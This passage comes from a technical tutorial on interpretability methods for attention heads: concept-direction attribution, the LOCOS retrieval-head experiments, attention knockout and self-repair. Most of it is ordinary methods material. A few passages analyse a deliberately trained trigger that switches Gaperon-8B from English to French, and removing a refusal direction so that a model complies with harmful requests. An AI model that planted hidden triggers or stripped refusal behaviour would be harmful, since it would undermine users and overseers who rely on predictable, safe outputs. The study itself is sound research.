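Cunningham and Muça Cirone found that in Llama-3.1-8B, the cosine similarity between a source's transformed value and the attention block's output varied widely, averaging about 0.01 with many values on either side of zero. For tokens after the first, attention weight times length accounted for 58 percent of the variance in the signed version of their measure, while attention weight times cosine similarity accounted for 83 percent. The signed version counts parts pointing against the output as negative. They measured direction relative to the block's own output, but weighting by length also ignores how well a transformed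 value aligns with a concept direction.

The scores are still useful as upper limits. The first token in the example head, for instance, can't add or subtract more than 0.07 along any concept direction. We can use a low score to rule out a large direct contribution to any concept before choosing one, though a high score shows only that a large contribution is possible.

Large vectors can also cancel each other. Suppose two sources add (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.1) at the destination. Each vector has a length of about 0.61, but their sum, (0, 0.2), has a length of only 0.2. If the concept direction is (1, 0), both sources score highly even though their combined effect on the concept is zero. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) states the general rule that the sum of the weighted lengths is an upper limit on the length of a head's output. In the example head, the weighted lengths total 1.17, but the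 output could be as short as 0.474, the amount it adds along the sentiment direction.

The order of operations also matters, because the vectors from different heads can cancel. To score a source for a whole layer, *Attention is Not Only a Weight* adds the vectors that all the heads moved from that source and then takes the length of the sum. If two heads moved (0.6, 0.1) and (−0.6, 0.1) from the same source, this would give a score of 0.2, while adding the two vectors' lengths would give about 1.22.

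## Projecting each source token's contribution onto the concept direction

Weighting by length leaves out a vector's direction. If we replace the length with a dot product, we get each source's direct contribution to the concept score:

direct contribution of source j = a_j × (f_j · v)

Since v has length one, this equals the length of the weighted vector times the cosine of its angle with v. It therefore keeps the correction for short vectors and also measures how far the weighted vector points along or against v.

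| Source position | Attention weight a_j | Dot product of f_j with v | Direct contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | 0.02 | 0.014 |
| "loved" | 0.10 | 3.0 | 0.300 |
| "film" | 0.05 | −0.4 | −0.020 |
| Comma | 0.15 | 1.2 | 0.180 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.474 |

"Loved" now ranks first, with 63 percent of the total, and the comma adds 38 percent. "Film", which tied for first when we weighted by length, now ranks last.

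### The full accounting

The same calculation works for every head. Because the residual stream is a sum, we can take the dot product of each part with v and add up the results:

concept score = starting vector · v
 + Σ a_j (f_j · v), over all layers, heads and sources
 + Σ MLP output · v, over all layers
 + biases · v

The sums include only the layers up to the one where we read the score. *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (Ferrando, Gállego and colleagues, 2023) derived the same equation for the logit of an output token.

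Suppose that the concept score at the full stop is 2.10 after layer 10. A made-up breakdown could look like this:

| Part of the residual stream at the full stop | Contribution to the concept score |
|---|---|
| Starting vector | −0.100 |
| The example head | 0.474 |
| All other heads | 1.076 |
| MLP outputs | 0.600 |
| Biases | 0.050 |
| Total | 2.100 |

Attention accounts for 1.55 of the 2.10, and we can divide all of that among pairs of head and source. The equation doesn't assign the 0.60 from the MLPs to any source position, although some of it may depend on earlier words. For example, a head in layer 3 might copy information about "loved" to the full stop in a form that has no component along v. If an MLP in layer 6 then turns that information into positive sentiment, the equation attributes the sentiment to the MLP and none of it to "loved".

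Some models add a fixed bias to every value vector, and the output matrix maps this bias to a constant vector. Because a head's attention weights sum to one, the head writes one copy of this constant wherever it attends. If we leave the constant inside f_j, each source gets credit for it in proportion to its attention weight, so a sink with 70 percent of the attention gets 70 percent of the constant. Listing the constant with the other biases avoids this.

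The equation holds for any direction, including a random one. Checking that its two sides match can therefore reveal arithmetic errors, but it can't show whether v represents sentiment.

### When the sum is exact

For a direction in the residual stream, the equation is exact apart from rounding. Each head normalizes the vectors it reads, but we compute f_j from the normalized vector that the head received, so normalization introduces no error. If we subtracted one contribution from the residual stream at the reading layer and changed nothing else, the concept score would fall by that amount.

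Logits are different because the model normalizes the final residual stream before computing them. If we keep the scaling factor from the actual run, the contributions still add up to the logit, but a contribution no longer equals how much the logit would change if we removed it. Removing a vector also changes the length of the residual stream, which rescales everything else.

This error can be large. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* (2025) compared the two quantities for every attention head in GPT-2 Small, using the logit of the correct next token in 1,000 sequences. The average difference was 49 percent of the size of the true direct effect. It was zero in a version of the model retrained to work without layer normalization.

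Projections may rank components more reliably than they measure the size of each contribution. *How does GPT-2 compute greater-than?* (2023) used projections to study how the model compares numbers, then repeated the analysis by intervening on the direct paths to the output, and the results differed only in magnitude. This is one task in one small model, but it suggests that the frozen scale does not always distort the conclusions.

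A concept score on the raw residual stream avoids the problem, but the problem returns for probes trained on normalized vectors and for models, such as Gemma 3, that normalize the attention block's output before adding it to the residual stream. In these models, the contributions add up exactly if every f_j is scaled by the factor from the actual run and by the learned multiplier for each entry of the vector. However, the factor depends on all the heads in the layer, so removing one source would also change the contributions of the others.

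### Computing the contributions

The calculation takes one run of the model:

1. Choose the direction v, the destination position and the layer at which to read the score.
2. Run the model on the prompt. Up to the chosen layer, record each head's attention weights from the destination and its value vectors at every source. Record the starting vector and the MLP outputs at the destination as well.
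3. For each head, multiply v by the transpose of the output matrix. This gives a short vector p, whose dot product with a value vector equals f_j · v.
4. For each source, multiply the attention weight by the dot product of the value vector with p.
5. Add up all the parts and compare the total with the concept score measured directly. A mismatch usually means that a bias or a normalization step is missing.

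The method needs little computation because step 3 lets us avoid computing the full vectors f_j. For a model with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers of 32 heads, each with 128 dimensions, a prompt of 1,000 tokens gives about a million pairs of head and source. Step 4 then takes about 130 million multiplications, compared with about 8 trillion to run the model on the prompt.

Many fast implementations of attention never store the attention weights, but one can recompute them for a single destination from its query and the stored keys. In many recent models, several heads share the same value vectors. Each head still has its own output matrix, and therefore its own p, so these heads can make different contributions from the same source. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) gives the adjustments for the Llama family.

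### Choices that change the answer

Although the arithmetic is exact, the result depends on several decisions that the researcher makes.

Two estimates of the concept direction can give different results for some sources even when they are as similar as the probe and the difference of means in GPT-2 Small, which have a cosine similarity of 0.991. If we rotated v by the angle between those two, the contribution of "loved" in the example head would stay between 0.26 and 0.33, and the comma's between 0.15 and 0.21. But "film" has a long vector almost perpendicular to v, so its contribution could rise from −0.020 to 0.034. When a long vector makes a small contribution, even the sign of that contribution is unreliable.

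The contribution of "film" could reach 0.26 at a similarity of 0.726, the lowest among the five methods that Tigges and colleagues compared. That might put "film" above "loved". Checking the result with a second direction takes almost no extra work. Where the two disagree, the difference of means is often easier to interpret, because a probe's weights can include components that only cancel out irrelevant variation in the training examples.

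Reading the concept direction at a later layer includes more attention heads, but it also leaves more MLPs between the early heads and the reading, and the MLPs' contributions aren't attributed to source tokens. *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) computed a difference-of-means direction for refusing harmful requests at every layer, then chose the layer where the direction most influenced whether the model refused. That layer can differ from the one where a probe is most accurate.

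**The baseline.** A concept score of zero has no special meaning, so it often makes sense to explain a difference between two scores. One option is to compare two prompts. Suppose we replace "loved" with "saw", and the head's weight on that word falls from 0.10 to 0.04 while the dot product falls from 3.0 to 0.2. The contribution falls from 0.300 to 0.008, a difference of 0.292, which we can split exactly:

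difference = average weight × change in dot product + average dot product × change in weight
 = 0.07 × 2.8 + 1.6 × 0.06
 = 0.196 + 0.096

About two thirds of the difference comes from what the head would write, and a third from its attending more to "loved" than to "saw". Such a comparison also removes anything that is the same in both prompts, such as the biases. It requires prompts whose tokens line up, and the result depends on which prompts are compared. Comparing "loved" with "hated" instead of "saw" would measure positive sentiment against negative sentiment rather than against a neutral sentence.

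Another option is to compare two directions on the same prompt. To find out why a model wrote "has" instead of "have", Ferrando and colleagues subtracted each token's contribution to the logit of "have" from its contribution to the logit of "has". This is the same as using the difference between the two tokens' directions as v. The subtraction cancels contributions that raise both logits equally, for instance because the sentence needs a verb.

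Contributions are additive, so we can sum them over the tokens of a word or phrase. Chughtai and colleagues grouped the tokens of factual prompts into the subject, such as "Kobe Bryant", and the relation, such as "plays the sport of". They called a head a subject head if its average contribution from the subject was more than ten times its contribution from the relation. They considered this grouping reasonable for short prompts but warned that it can mislead in longer ones, where tokens in between may store information from elsewhere in the prompt.

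A group that is too narrow can miss most of the signal. In *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*, Popovič and Färber trained probes to identify which of five relations a text expressed, such as one thing crossing another. The probes were about 90 to 91 percent accurate when given each head's whole output, but only about 65 percent accurate when given just what the heads had moved from the last token of the name that appears first in the text. Much of the information about the relation came from other positions, even though earlier research found that models collect information about a named thing at the last token of its name.

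A long group can also have a high total because it contains many tokens. The average contribution per token corrects for this and is better for finding unusually important passages, but the total is the right measure for finding where most of the score came from.

**Signed or absolute values.** Suppose a second head contributes −0.25 from "loved". With the example head's 0.30, the signed total is 0.05 and the absolute total is 0.55. The signed total measures how much "loved" raised the score, but it hides two large contributions that nearly cancel. Percentages of the signed total are also hard to interpret, because 0.30 is 600 percent of 0.05. Reporting positive and negative contributions separately before adding them makes the cancellation visible.

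Negative contributions can be a head's main effect. *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models* (2026) studied a transformer that fills in Sudoku-style number grids. Some heads lowered the logits of digits that already appeared in a particular row, column or box. Replacing the output of one such head with its average raised those logits by 1.43, while the logits of control digits fell by 0.17. A method that counted only positive contributions would have missed this suppression.

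### From output tokens to concepts

The method grew out of direct logit attribution, which measures how much each part of a model adds to the logit of a particular output token. To compute logits, the model multiplies the final residual stream by the unembedding matrix, which contains one vector for each token in the vocabulary. So the logit of "basketball" is a concept score with the vector for "basketball" as v, except that the model applies a final normalization first and this vector doesn't have length one.

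Direct logit attribution normally treats each head as a unit. In 2023, Ferrando et al. and Chughtai et al. both split each head's contribution by source token instead. Chughtai et al. call heads that draw on both the subject and the relation "mixed heads".

Ferrando and colleagues tested how well the contributions identified the words that determine correct grammar. When the model must choose between "has" and "have", for example, the relevant word is the main noun of the subject. They added up each position's contributions over all layers and ranked the positions by total. In GPT-2 Small, the relevant words ranked higher than they did with methods based on gradients or on deleting words, and larger models gave similar results. The test assumes that the model relies on the same words a grammarian would, which is plausible but not certain for sentences it gets right.

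Images allow a more direct check because we can see where an object is. *Interpreting CLIP's Image Representation via Text-Based Decomposition* (Gandelsman, Efros and Steinhardt, 2023) studies CLIP, a model that represents images and text in the same space. CLIP's image encoder is a transformer that treats small patches of an image as tokens. A phrase such as "a photo of a dog" gives a direction in that space, and each patch contributes directly along it through each attention head.

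Adding these contributions over heads gave a map of the image that outlined the object better than earlier methods that used CLIP without further training. Contributions along a concept direction can therefore locate the source of a concept quite precisely, at least when the concept belongs to a visible region. CLIP also suits the method unusually well, because little of its final representation lacks a source position. When Gandelsman and colleagues replaced the direct contributions of all the MLPs with their averages, image classification accuracy fell by only 1 to 3 percentage points.

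Bu and Gandelsman (2025), in *Interpreting ResNet-based CLIP via Neuron-Attention Decomposition*, applied the same sum to an older version of CLIP whose only attention layer is at the end. That layer's output is the whole image representation, so the sum over heads and patches accounts for all of it, with no MLP outputs or starting vector left over. They also split each contribution among the neurons that feed the attention layer.

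In *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024), Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues calculated how much each source position in a language model contributed to directions learned by sparse autoencoders, rather than to output tokens. A sparse autoencoder is a small network that learns to describe a model's internal vectors as combinations of a few directions, many of which correspond to recognizable concepts. One direction was active inside questions, and another was active when "board" had followed an earlier copy of the current token. They trained each autoencoder on the output of a single attention layer, so they could attribute a direction's activity to sources in that layer without any MLP terms.

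*The SuperActivator Mechanism* (2025) used the same projection for any concept with a direction v. For every concept and model it studied, it found heads that both attend according to v and write along v.

A direction can matter even when it makes up only a small part of what a head writes. *Inside the LLM Word Factory* (2026) examined how a model assembles a word split into several tokens. Three heads in layer 1 carried information from the first piece. Their vectors had an average cosine similarity of only 0.053 with the direction of the word's usual embedding, compared with −0.01 for the other heads, but their combined projection onto that direction correlated at 0.52 with how well the model recognized the word. When the researchers replaced internal vectors with those from another run, almost all of the effect came from the value vectors at the first piece, and replacing the attention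 weights made almost no difference.

Raising an output token's logit makes that token more likely, but the model may not use a concept direction at all. For refusal, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* therefore tested whether removing the direction made the model comply with harmful requests and whether adding it made the model refuse harmless ones.

Without such tests, direct contributions explain only the reading, as Popovič and Färber note about their probes in *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models*. In individual examples where the probe correctly identified the relation "crosses", the word "crosses" often had a high score, but so did "bridge". The probe may have learned that bridges tend to cross things. When they compared the scores with lists of typical words for each relation, only 5 to 8 percent of the probe's errors clearly fit this pattern.

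### A test on long-context retrieval

The most thorough test of these contributions in language models is Logit-Contribution Scoring (LOCOS), from the July 2026 paper *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads*. Gema, Alex and Minervini used it to look for the heads that find an answer in a long text. Earlier methods checked whether a head attended to the same token that the model then produced. This works when the model copies an answer word for word, but it can fail when the model has to make an inference. For example, if the answer is the name "Yuki", a useful head might attend to "Eiffel Tower" while writing a vector that points toward "Yuki".

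LOCOS starts with the direct contribution of each source to the logit of the correct answer token y:

φ_j = a_j × (f_j · u_y)

Here u_y is the vector for y in the unembedding matrix. The test prompts came from NoLiMa, a benchmark that hides a short relevant passage in a text of 1,000 to 5,000 tokens and asks a question that shares few words with it. For each head, LOCOS compares the relevant passage with the rest of the text:

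score = Σ φ_j inside the passage − (passage length ÷ length of the rest) × Σ φ_j outside the passage

It then averages this score over all the answer tokens that the model got right.

The adjustment for length has a large effect. In an illustrative calculation from the paper, a 12-token passage contributes 4.7 to the logit of "Yuki" through one head, while the other 2,988 tokens contribute 58.3. An average stretch of 12 tokens outside the passage therefore contributes only 0.23, so the head gets a high score of about 4.5 even though most of what it adds to the logit comes from outside the passage. A high LOCOS score means that a head treats the passage differently from the rest of the text, not that most of the logit came from the passage.

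To test the scores, Gema, Alex and Minervini disabled the highest-ranked heads in six models: three sizes of Qwen3, two of Gemma 3, and OLMo-3.1-32B. They replaced each head's query vector with an average one, so the head could no longer choose where to attend based on the question. They then measured answers on 800 new prompts with ROUGE-L, which runs from 0 to 1 and reflects how much of the correct answer appears in the model's response. These are the results for Qwen3-8B, which has 1,152 heads:

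| How the researchers chose the 50 disabled heads | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|
| No heads disabled | 0.401 |
| LOCOS | 0.000 |
| Attention weights, with the same comparison of passage and rest | 0.148 |
| Token matching, on prompts that require copying | 0.292 |
| Token matching, on NoLiMa prompts | 0.337 |

Disabling random heads left the score between 0.358 and 0.402, however many were disabled. Disabling just five LOCOS heads lowered it to 0.321. Disabling 50 brought ROUGE-L close to zero in five of the six models and to 0.077 in Qwen3-32B.

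The attention-only control tests how much the dot product adds. It uses the LOCOS formula but replaces φ_j with the attention weight a_j. In Qwen3-8B, this control lowered the score from 0.401 to 0.148, so most of the effect didn't require information about what the heads write. Much of the effect comes from comparing the relevant passage with the rest of the text, partly because this stops the attention sink from dominating.

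The dot product still helped in Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Qwen3-32B, where LOCOS reached 0.077 and the control 0.346. The two methods did about equally well in Qwen3-14B and OLMo-3.1-32B. In Gemma-3-27B, attention weights alone did better. After disabling 20 heads, ROUGE-L was 0.118 with attention weights alone and 0.369 with LOCOS. Gema, Alex and Minervini conclude that including the dot product mainly makes the method more reliable across models, which is fair despite the Gemma-3-27B result.

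The damage was fairly specific to retrieval. Disabling the LOCOS heads left simple arithmetic and recall of memorized facts near their usual level. In Qwen3-8B, accuracy fell from 0.55 to 0.08 on questions that combine several paragraphs and from 0.62 to 0.20 on a task that requires tracking objects through a story. LOCOS's advantage over token matching was less consistent on these two tasks. Disabling the LOCOS heads did the most damage in 6 of the 12 combinations of model and task. On the questions about several paragraphs, disabling the heads chosen by token matching did more damage in both Gemma models and OLMo.

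### The circularity objection

One could object that the test is circular. LOCOS picks heads that raise the logit of the correct answer, so disabling them should lower that logit even if they have nothing to do with retrieval.

To check this, Gema, Alex and Minervini disabled the heads with the most negative scores. According to the paper, these heads also contribute strongly to the correct answer's logit, but mostly from tokens outside the relevant passage. Disabling 50 of them left ROUGE-L near its original level, about the same as disabling random heads. A head's importance for this task therefore depends on which tokens its contribution comes from, not just on how large the contribution is.

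The control is imperfect because a head can also get a negative score when its output from the passage tokens pushes against the correct answer. Disabling such a head would raise that answer's logit instead of lowering it. A stricter control would use only heads with large positive contributions from the rest of the text. Even so, the result is evidence against the simplest version of the objection.

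### Direct contributions and total effects

LOCOS treats a head's output as if it went straight to the logits, but later layers also process that output and can change its effect. Gema, Alex and Minervini list three sources of error. The final normalization rescales every contribution, though by about the same factor for all heads at a given token. Later heads can strengthen or cancel what an earlier head wrote. A later MLP can turn a vector with no component along the answer's direction into one that points toward it, so a head can be essential and still have a direct contribution of zero.

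The equation correctly gives what each head wrote along v, and it counts whatever later layers add as separate terms for those layers. The error comes from treating a head's direct contribution as its total effect, and it should be largest for early heads because more layers follow them. This could explain why the top LOCOS heads in the Qwen3 models are all in the last quarter of the layers.

As a check, the team used a tuned lens, which learns a linear correction for each layer so that the layer's residual stream better predicts the final output. In Gemma-3-27B, the corrected scores still favored late layers, although two heads in layer 11 also stood out. When the team disabled many heads, the correction closed much of the gap with the attention-only control, but the heads at the top of its ranking were worse. The direct-path assumption therefore only partly explains the reversal in that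 model. Gemma 3 also normalizes the attention block's output, which the LOCOS formula omits, and this may have affected the ranking too.

A linear correction can't account for what MLPs do, so the team used activation patching, which replaces an internal activation with its value from another prompt and measures the effect. They ran each model on a prompt without a usable passage, inserted one head's output from a run with the passage, and measured how much the correct answer gained relative to its strongest competitor. This captures everything that later layers do with the head's output, but it requires a separate run for every head, so it took about a hundred times as much computation as LOCOS.

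LOCOS and patching mostly ranked different heads highest. Their top tens shared only two heads in Qwen3-8B and three in Gemma-3-12B. That is far more than the 0.1 or so expected by chance, but it means that most of the top LOCOS heads had less individual effect than other heads did. In Gemma-3-12B, LOCOS, unlike patching, also ranked several first-layer heads highly.

There are two plausible explanations. Later layers may cancel much of what these heads write, which would make their direct contributions misleading. Or several heads may do the same thing, so that changing one has little effect but disabling all of them has a large one. The large drop after disabling 50 heads fits the second explanation but doesn't rule out the first for any particular head. Gema, Alex and Minervini therefore treat the top heads as collectively important.

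These experiments also test the ranking of heads more than the ranking of sources. Disabling a head changes what it reads from every position at once, so the results can't confirm that a particular token made the contribution the equation assigns to it. Testing that requires blocking the head's access to that token alone.

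## Attention knockout: cutting the path from a source token

To find out whether anything depended on a source token, we can cut the connection to it and run the model again. Attention knockout does this by preventing a destination from attending to chosen sources:

1. Run the model normally and record the concept score at the destination, or the probability of the model's answer.
2. Choose the source positions, the attention heads and a window, which is a range of consecutive layers.
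3. Run the model again. In each chosen head, set the score between the destination's query and each chosen source's key to minus infinity before the softmax.
4. Compare the two runs, then move the window and repeat to find the layers where the connection matters.

The exponential of minus infinity is zero, so the blocked source token gets an attention weight of zero. The causal mask blocks attention to later tokens in the same way. The source token stays in the prompt, and every other position can still attend to it.

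### Tracing factual recall

Geva and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 to study how models recall facts. They used 1,209 prompts for GPT-2 XL (48 layers) and 1,199 for GPT-J (28 layers). Each prompt gave a subject and a relation, such as "Beats Music is owned by", and the model had correctly predicted the next token, here "Apple".

"Dissecting Recall of Factual Associations in Auto-Regressive Language Models" blocked attention from the final position to the subject tokens and, separately, to the other tokens, which express the relation. Each block covered every head in a window of nine layers in GPT-2 XL or five in GPT-J. Blocking the subject tokens cut the answer's probability by up to 60 percent, with the largest effect in the middle and upper layers. Blocking the other tokens cut it by 35 to 45 percent, at earlier layers. The final position therefore seems to collect the relation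 first and the information about the subject later.

They also blocked attention to all but one of the subject tokens in GPT-2 XL. The model usually kept its prediction when the last subject token ("Music" in "Beats Music") was the one left unblocked, but the answer's probability typically fell by 50 to 100 percent when it was an earlier one.

Another test used the attention blocks' outputs, which is closer to measuring a concept score. For 68.2 percent of the prompts, at least one attention block in GPT-2 XL produced a vector that favored the model's answer over every other token. The share fell to 30.2 percent when the final position couldn't attend to the subject.

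Relative changes in probability are hard to compare across prompts. Falls from 0.90 to 0.36 and from 0.10 to 0.04 are both 60 percent, but the first changes the log-odds by 2.8 and the second by 1.0. Relative changes in log probability have a similar problem. As *A Systematic Study of Small Language Models on Abstract Reasoning Tasks* (2026) notes, the same absolute change looks larger in a model that was initially more confident. With a concept score, we can report the absolute change along one direction at one layer.

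### What a knockout measures in one head

A knockout does more than remove a source's contribution, because the softmax makes the remaining weights sum to one again. Let a be the blocked source's attention weight, f its transformed value and o the head's original output. Every other weight grows by a factor of 1/(1 − a), so the head now writes

new output = (o − a f) / (1 − a)

Subtracting o and taking the dot product with v gives

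change in concept score = a/(1 − a) × (o · v − f · v)

Blocking a source therefore lowers the score only if the source's dot product with v is larger than the whole head output's, which is 0.474 in the example head. The table compares blocking a source with removing its contribution and leaving the other weights unchanged.

| Blocked source | Attention weight a | Change without rescaling | Change from knockout |
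|---|---|---|---|
| First token | 0.70 | −0.014 | +1.06 |
| "loved" | 0.10 | −0.300 | −0.28 |
| "film" | 0.05 | +0.020 | +0.05 |
| Comma | 0.15 | −0.180 | −0.13 |

The two methods give similar results for "loved" and the comma, but knocking out the first token raises the score by about 76 times that token's contribution. The first token had 70 percent of the attention, which moves to the other three sources and more than triples their weights.

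*Attention Sink Forges Native MoE in Attention Layers* (2026) describes the same effect, starting with the sink in place. If the sink's value vector is close to zero, the head's output is what it would write without the sink, multiplied by one minus the sink's weight. Blocking the sink removes this scaling, so the head's output grows.

The output after a knockout is the weighted average of the other sources' transformed values, so a knockout is equivalent to replacing f with that average. For "loved", it replaces a dot product of 3.0 with 0.193. The result therefore compares reading "loved" with reading an average of the other tokens, not with reading nothing.

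The effect of blocking two tokens together can differ from the sum of their separate effects. Blocking "loved" alone lowers the score by 0.28 and blocking the comma alone lowers it by 0.13, but blocking both lowers it by 0.48. Blocking "loved" together with the first token raises the score by 0.33, even though both had made positive contributions.

This matters whenever a blocked phrase includes the start of the prompt, as the subject often does in factual prompts. When Geva and colleagues repeated their experiment but left the first position open, blocking the subject cut the answer's probability by at most 40 percent instead of 60. In GPT-J, the effect of blocking the other tokens in layers 5 to 20 shrank from about 20 percent to less than 5. The main peaks stayed at different layers for the subject and the relation, so the finding about their order still held, but the effect sizes depended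 heavily on the first token. It is safer to leave that token open unless it is the one under study.

### Removing or replacing the vector instead

One way to avoid rescaling is to keep the attention weights and set the source's value vector to zero. Mohebbi, Zuidema and colleagues call this value zeroing in *Quantifying Context Mixing in Transformers* (2023). Apart from any value bias, it changes the head's output by −a f, so the immediate change in the concept score is exactly minus the direct contribution. Setting the attention weight to zero after the softmax has the same effect.

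Geva and colleagues describe value zeroing as having the same blocking effect as a knockout. Both keep the source's content from reaching the destination, but when the source is the first token in the example head, value zeroing changes the score by −0.014 and a knockout changes it by +1.06.

Mohebbi and colleagues scored a source by how much the vector leaving the layer changed, so their measure includes the MLP. They tested it on BERT and two similar models, using sentences in which one word determines the correct grammar. For example, "pictures" requires "do" instead of "does" in "The pictures of Martha do not disgust Anne". Value zeroing gave more of the total score to such words than the other methods, including the norm-based ones, while raw attention weights did worse than random scores. Their measure uses cosine distance, which has no sign, so for a concept we would measure the change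 along v instead.

A zero vector is still an unusual input for a head. A value vector from a contrast prompt is more natural, and substituting it is a form of activation patching. If we use the value vector of "saw" from the earlier comparison and keep the attention weight at 0.10, the score falls by 0.28. This happens to match the knockout because the other tokens in the example also average about 0.2. The result depends on the contrast word, as in any comparison of two prompts.

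Effects can also combine across heads, so testing heads one at a time can miss much of what they do together. In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, replacing one head's output closed 17 percent of the gap between two runs, and replacing the outputs of two others together closed 7 percent. Replacing all three at once closed 39 percent.

**Key-value knockout.** When a model generates text, it usually stores the keys and values of earlier tokens in a key-value cache so that it doesn't have to compute them again. Researchers can cut a connection by zeroing the entries for chosen tokens. With a zeroed key, the source's score before the softmax becomes zero rather than minus infinity, so the source can still receive attention. If it ends up with weight b, the head writes

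new output = (1 − b) × weighted average of the other sources

An ordinary knockout sets b to 0, and value zeroing leaves it at a. If the key is zeroed, b depends on how a score of zero compares with the other scores, so the rescaling is harder to predict.

Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026), in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, used this method on Gaperon-8B. The model's developers had trained it to switch from English to French after a trigger of three Latin words (nine tokens). Kulumba and colleagues zeroed the cache entries for the trigger tokens in growing sets of layers. Zeroing layer 0 alone made the model prefer English, and the preference for French did not return as they added later layers. When they started at the last layer and worked backward, the late layers made no difference, and the preference for French faded gradually until they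 reached layer 17. They concluded that layers 0 and 17 were critical.

The evidence about which layers matter is weaker than the evidence that the model needs attention to read the trigger. Every set in the first series includes layer 0, so the series can't show whether later layers also matter. Zeroing an entry can also block its information from reaching the other trigger tokens, which have to combine into words before the trigger works. When Kulumba and colleagues used patching instead, the trigger signal reached the last position in layers 3 to 7. Removing the output of layer 17's attention block didn't reliably stop the switch to French.

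### Choosing the window

The choice of layers can matter as much as the choice of tokens. If a token is blocked in layer 16, a head in layer 17 may still read it. And any information that heads moved before the blocked layers is already in the destination's residual stream. For this reason, Geva and colleagues blocked several layers at a time. When they blocked the relation tokens in single layers of GPT-2 XL, the answer's probability barely changed. The effects grew as they blocked more layers at once.

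Very wide windows make it hard to tell which layers matter. A nine-layer window covers 37.5 percent of the layers in the smallest model in *Mamba Knockout for Unraveling Factual Information Flow* (Endy, Grosbard and colleagues, 2025). With a smaller window, the results for that model looked more like those for larger models. Wide windows also remove everything else the heads were reading from the blocked tokens.

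It therefore helps to report results for several window widths. Blocking attention in a narrow window can locate the layers where the destination token gets information from the source. Blocking it in every layer tests whether the destination depends on attending directly to that source.

### Routes through other positions

Blocking attention between two tokens in every layer still leaves indirect routes open. For example, if we block the full stop from attending to "loved", it can still get the sentiment from the comma, where an earlier head copied it.

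*Where Verdicts Form and Hazards Get Lost* (2026) studies safety verdicts in models that process both images and text, using pairs of prompts that differ in one word. Blocking the final token from attending to the changed word, even in all layers, left at least 92 percent of the difference between the two verdicts. The information must still have come from that word, because nothing else differed between the prompts.

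The text after the changed word carried the difference to the final token. Blocking that text from reading the changed word left 55 to 70 percent of the difference, and blocking the final token from reading the text left 18 to 51 percent when the blocked layers included the critical one. Blocking the final token from reading either the text or the changed word left only 12 to 20 percent. The direct route from the changed word to the final token mattered a little, but only when the route through the text was blocked.

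*Ask Twice, Look Twice* (2026) reports the same problem in another experiment with images and text. Blocking attention from the answer position to the question tokens changed which answer the model gave, but the model still always answered yes or no. The punctuation and answer instructions after the question could still attend to it and pass its content on. Blocking those tokens as well gave less clean results, which the paper uses only as supporting evidence.

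A small knockout effect therefore rules out a strong dependence on the direct route, but the source may still be important.

### Self-repair

A knockout can also have a small effect because later parts of the model compensate for what was removed, which is called self-repair. In *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, Rushing and Nanda (2024) give the example of a head that directly adds 0.5 to the correct token's logit. If removing the head lowers the logit by only 0.2, later components have made up the other 0.3. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they removed one attention layer, another compensated.

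Rushing and Nanda replaced the outputs of individual heads with outputs from unrelated text, across several families of models. Many heads in later layers showed partial self-repair. The repair varied widely from token to token and sometimes exceeded the head's original effect, in which case removing a helpful head improved the prediction.

Part of the self-repair that Rushing and Nanda measured came from the final normalization, which usually scales up the remaining logits after a head's output is removed. They estimated that this might account for 30 percent of the effect. A concept score computed on the raw residual stream avoids this part, but the normalization before each later block can still change what that block writes.

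Backup heads, which take over when primary heads stop working, are another possible cause. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) looked for eight known backups to three primary heads in GPT-2 small. Ranking heads by the effect of removing each one alone hardly separated the backups from the rest, with an AUC of 0.60 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect). Removing the three primary heads first, then ranking the others by how much their importance grew, raised the AUC to 0.94. The same approach could help with attention knockout, by blocking the strongest connections first and then retesting the rest.

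Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that much of this compensation doesn't require any component to switch on. A later neuron may always subtract part of what an earlier component writes. When the earlier component writes less, the neuron subtracts less, which looks like repair.

They tested this in four models that judged whether statements were true. In each model, they found one or two neurons that carried about half of the verdict. They gradually moved these neurons' activations from their normal values toward the values for a matching statement with the opposite answer, and measured how the contributions of later components changed. The contributions changed roughly in a straight line, whereas a backup that switched on would do little until the signal had fallen below some level. Of the 81 later directions they tested, 68 responded reliably, and 52 of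 those worked against the main neurons. Lines fitted to three settings explained 65 to 91 percent of the variance at intermediate settings, depending on the model.

Ahmad and colleagues selected directions that write words related to truth or falsity, so these proportions may not hold more generally. But their explanation also applies to a concept score. Suppose an MLP always subtracts 40 percent of the sentiment that the example head writes. Blocking "loved" lowers the head's output along v by 0.28, and the MLP then subtracts 0.11 less, so the score after the MLP falls by only 0.17. Reading the score both before and after the MLP therefore shows the immediate effect of the cut (0.28) and its effect after compensation (0.17).

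These studies removed heads, neurons or whole layers rather than single connections. Cutting a single connection may trigger less compensation, but there is no reason to assume it triggers none.

### Unnatural activations and gradual cuts

An intervention can put a model into a state it would never reach on ordinary text, so the output may change because the model is malfunctioning rather than because it lacks a particular piece of information. Blocking a sink clearly carries this risk, since it would make the example head write more than three times as much sentiment as before.

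Kulumba and colleagues saw this when they erased the trigger tokens with random noise. In 6 of 10 test cases, the model wrote repeated characters, code fragments or other broken text instead of normal English. They then reran their main measurements, replacing the trigger with common words such as "the" and "of". The two methods agreed to within about 3 percentage points in later layers. But at layer 3, restoring the last position's original vector recovered 47 percent of the trigger's effect with ordinary words and only 1 percent with noise. The noise had apparently disrupted the heads that would normally have finished reading the trigger.

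One check is to weaken the connection gradually instead of cutting it at once. Floro and Benedetto (2026) did this in *Cultural Binding Heads in Language Models*, using questions such as whether a Chinese person, a Caucasian American, or "either" should speak about feng shui. They found two or three candidate heads per model for connecting a cultural item with its associated group, then blocked the group's tokens from attending to the item. They measured how much the presence of that group made the model favor naming a group over answering "either". The knockout reduced this effect by 9 to 23 percent across eight models.

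They then varied the strength of the connection:

scaled output = knocked-out output + α × (normal output − knocked-out output)

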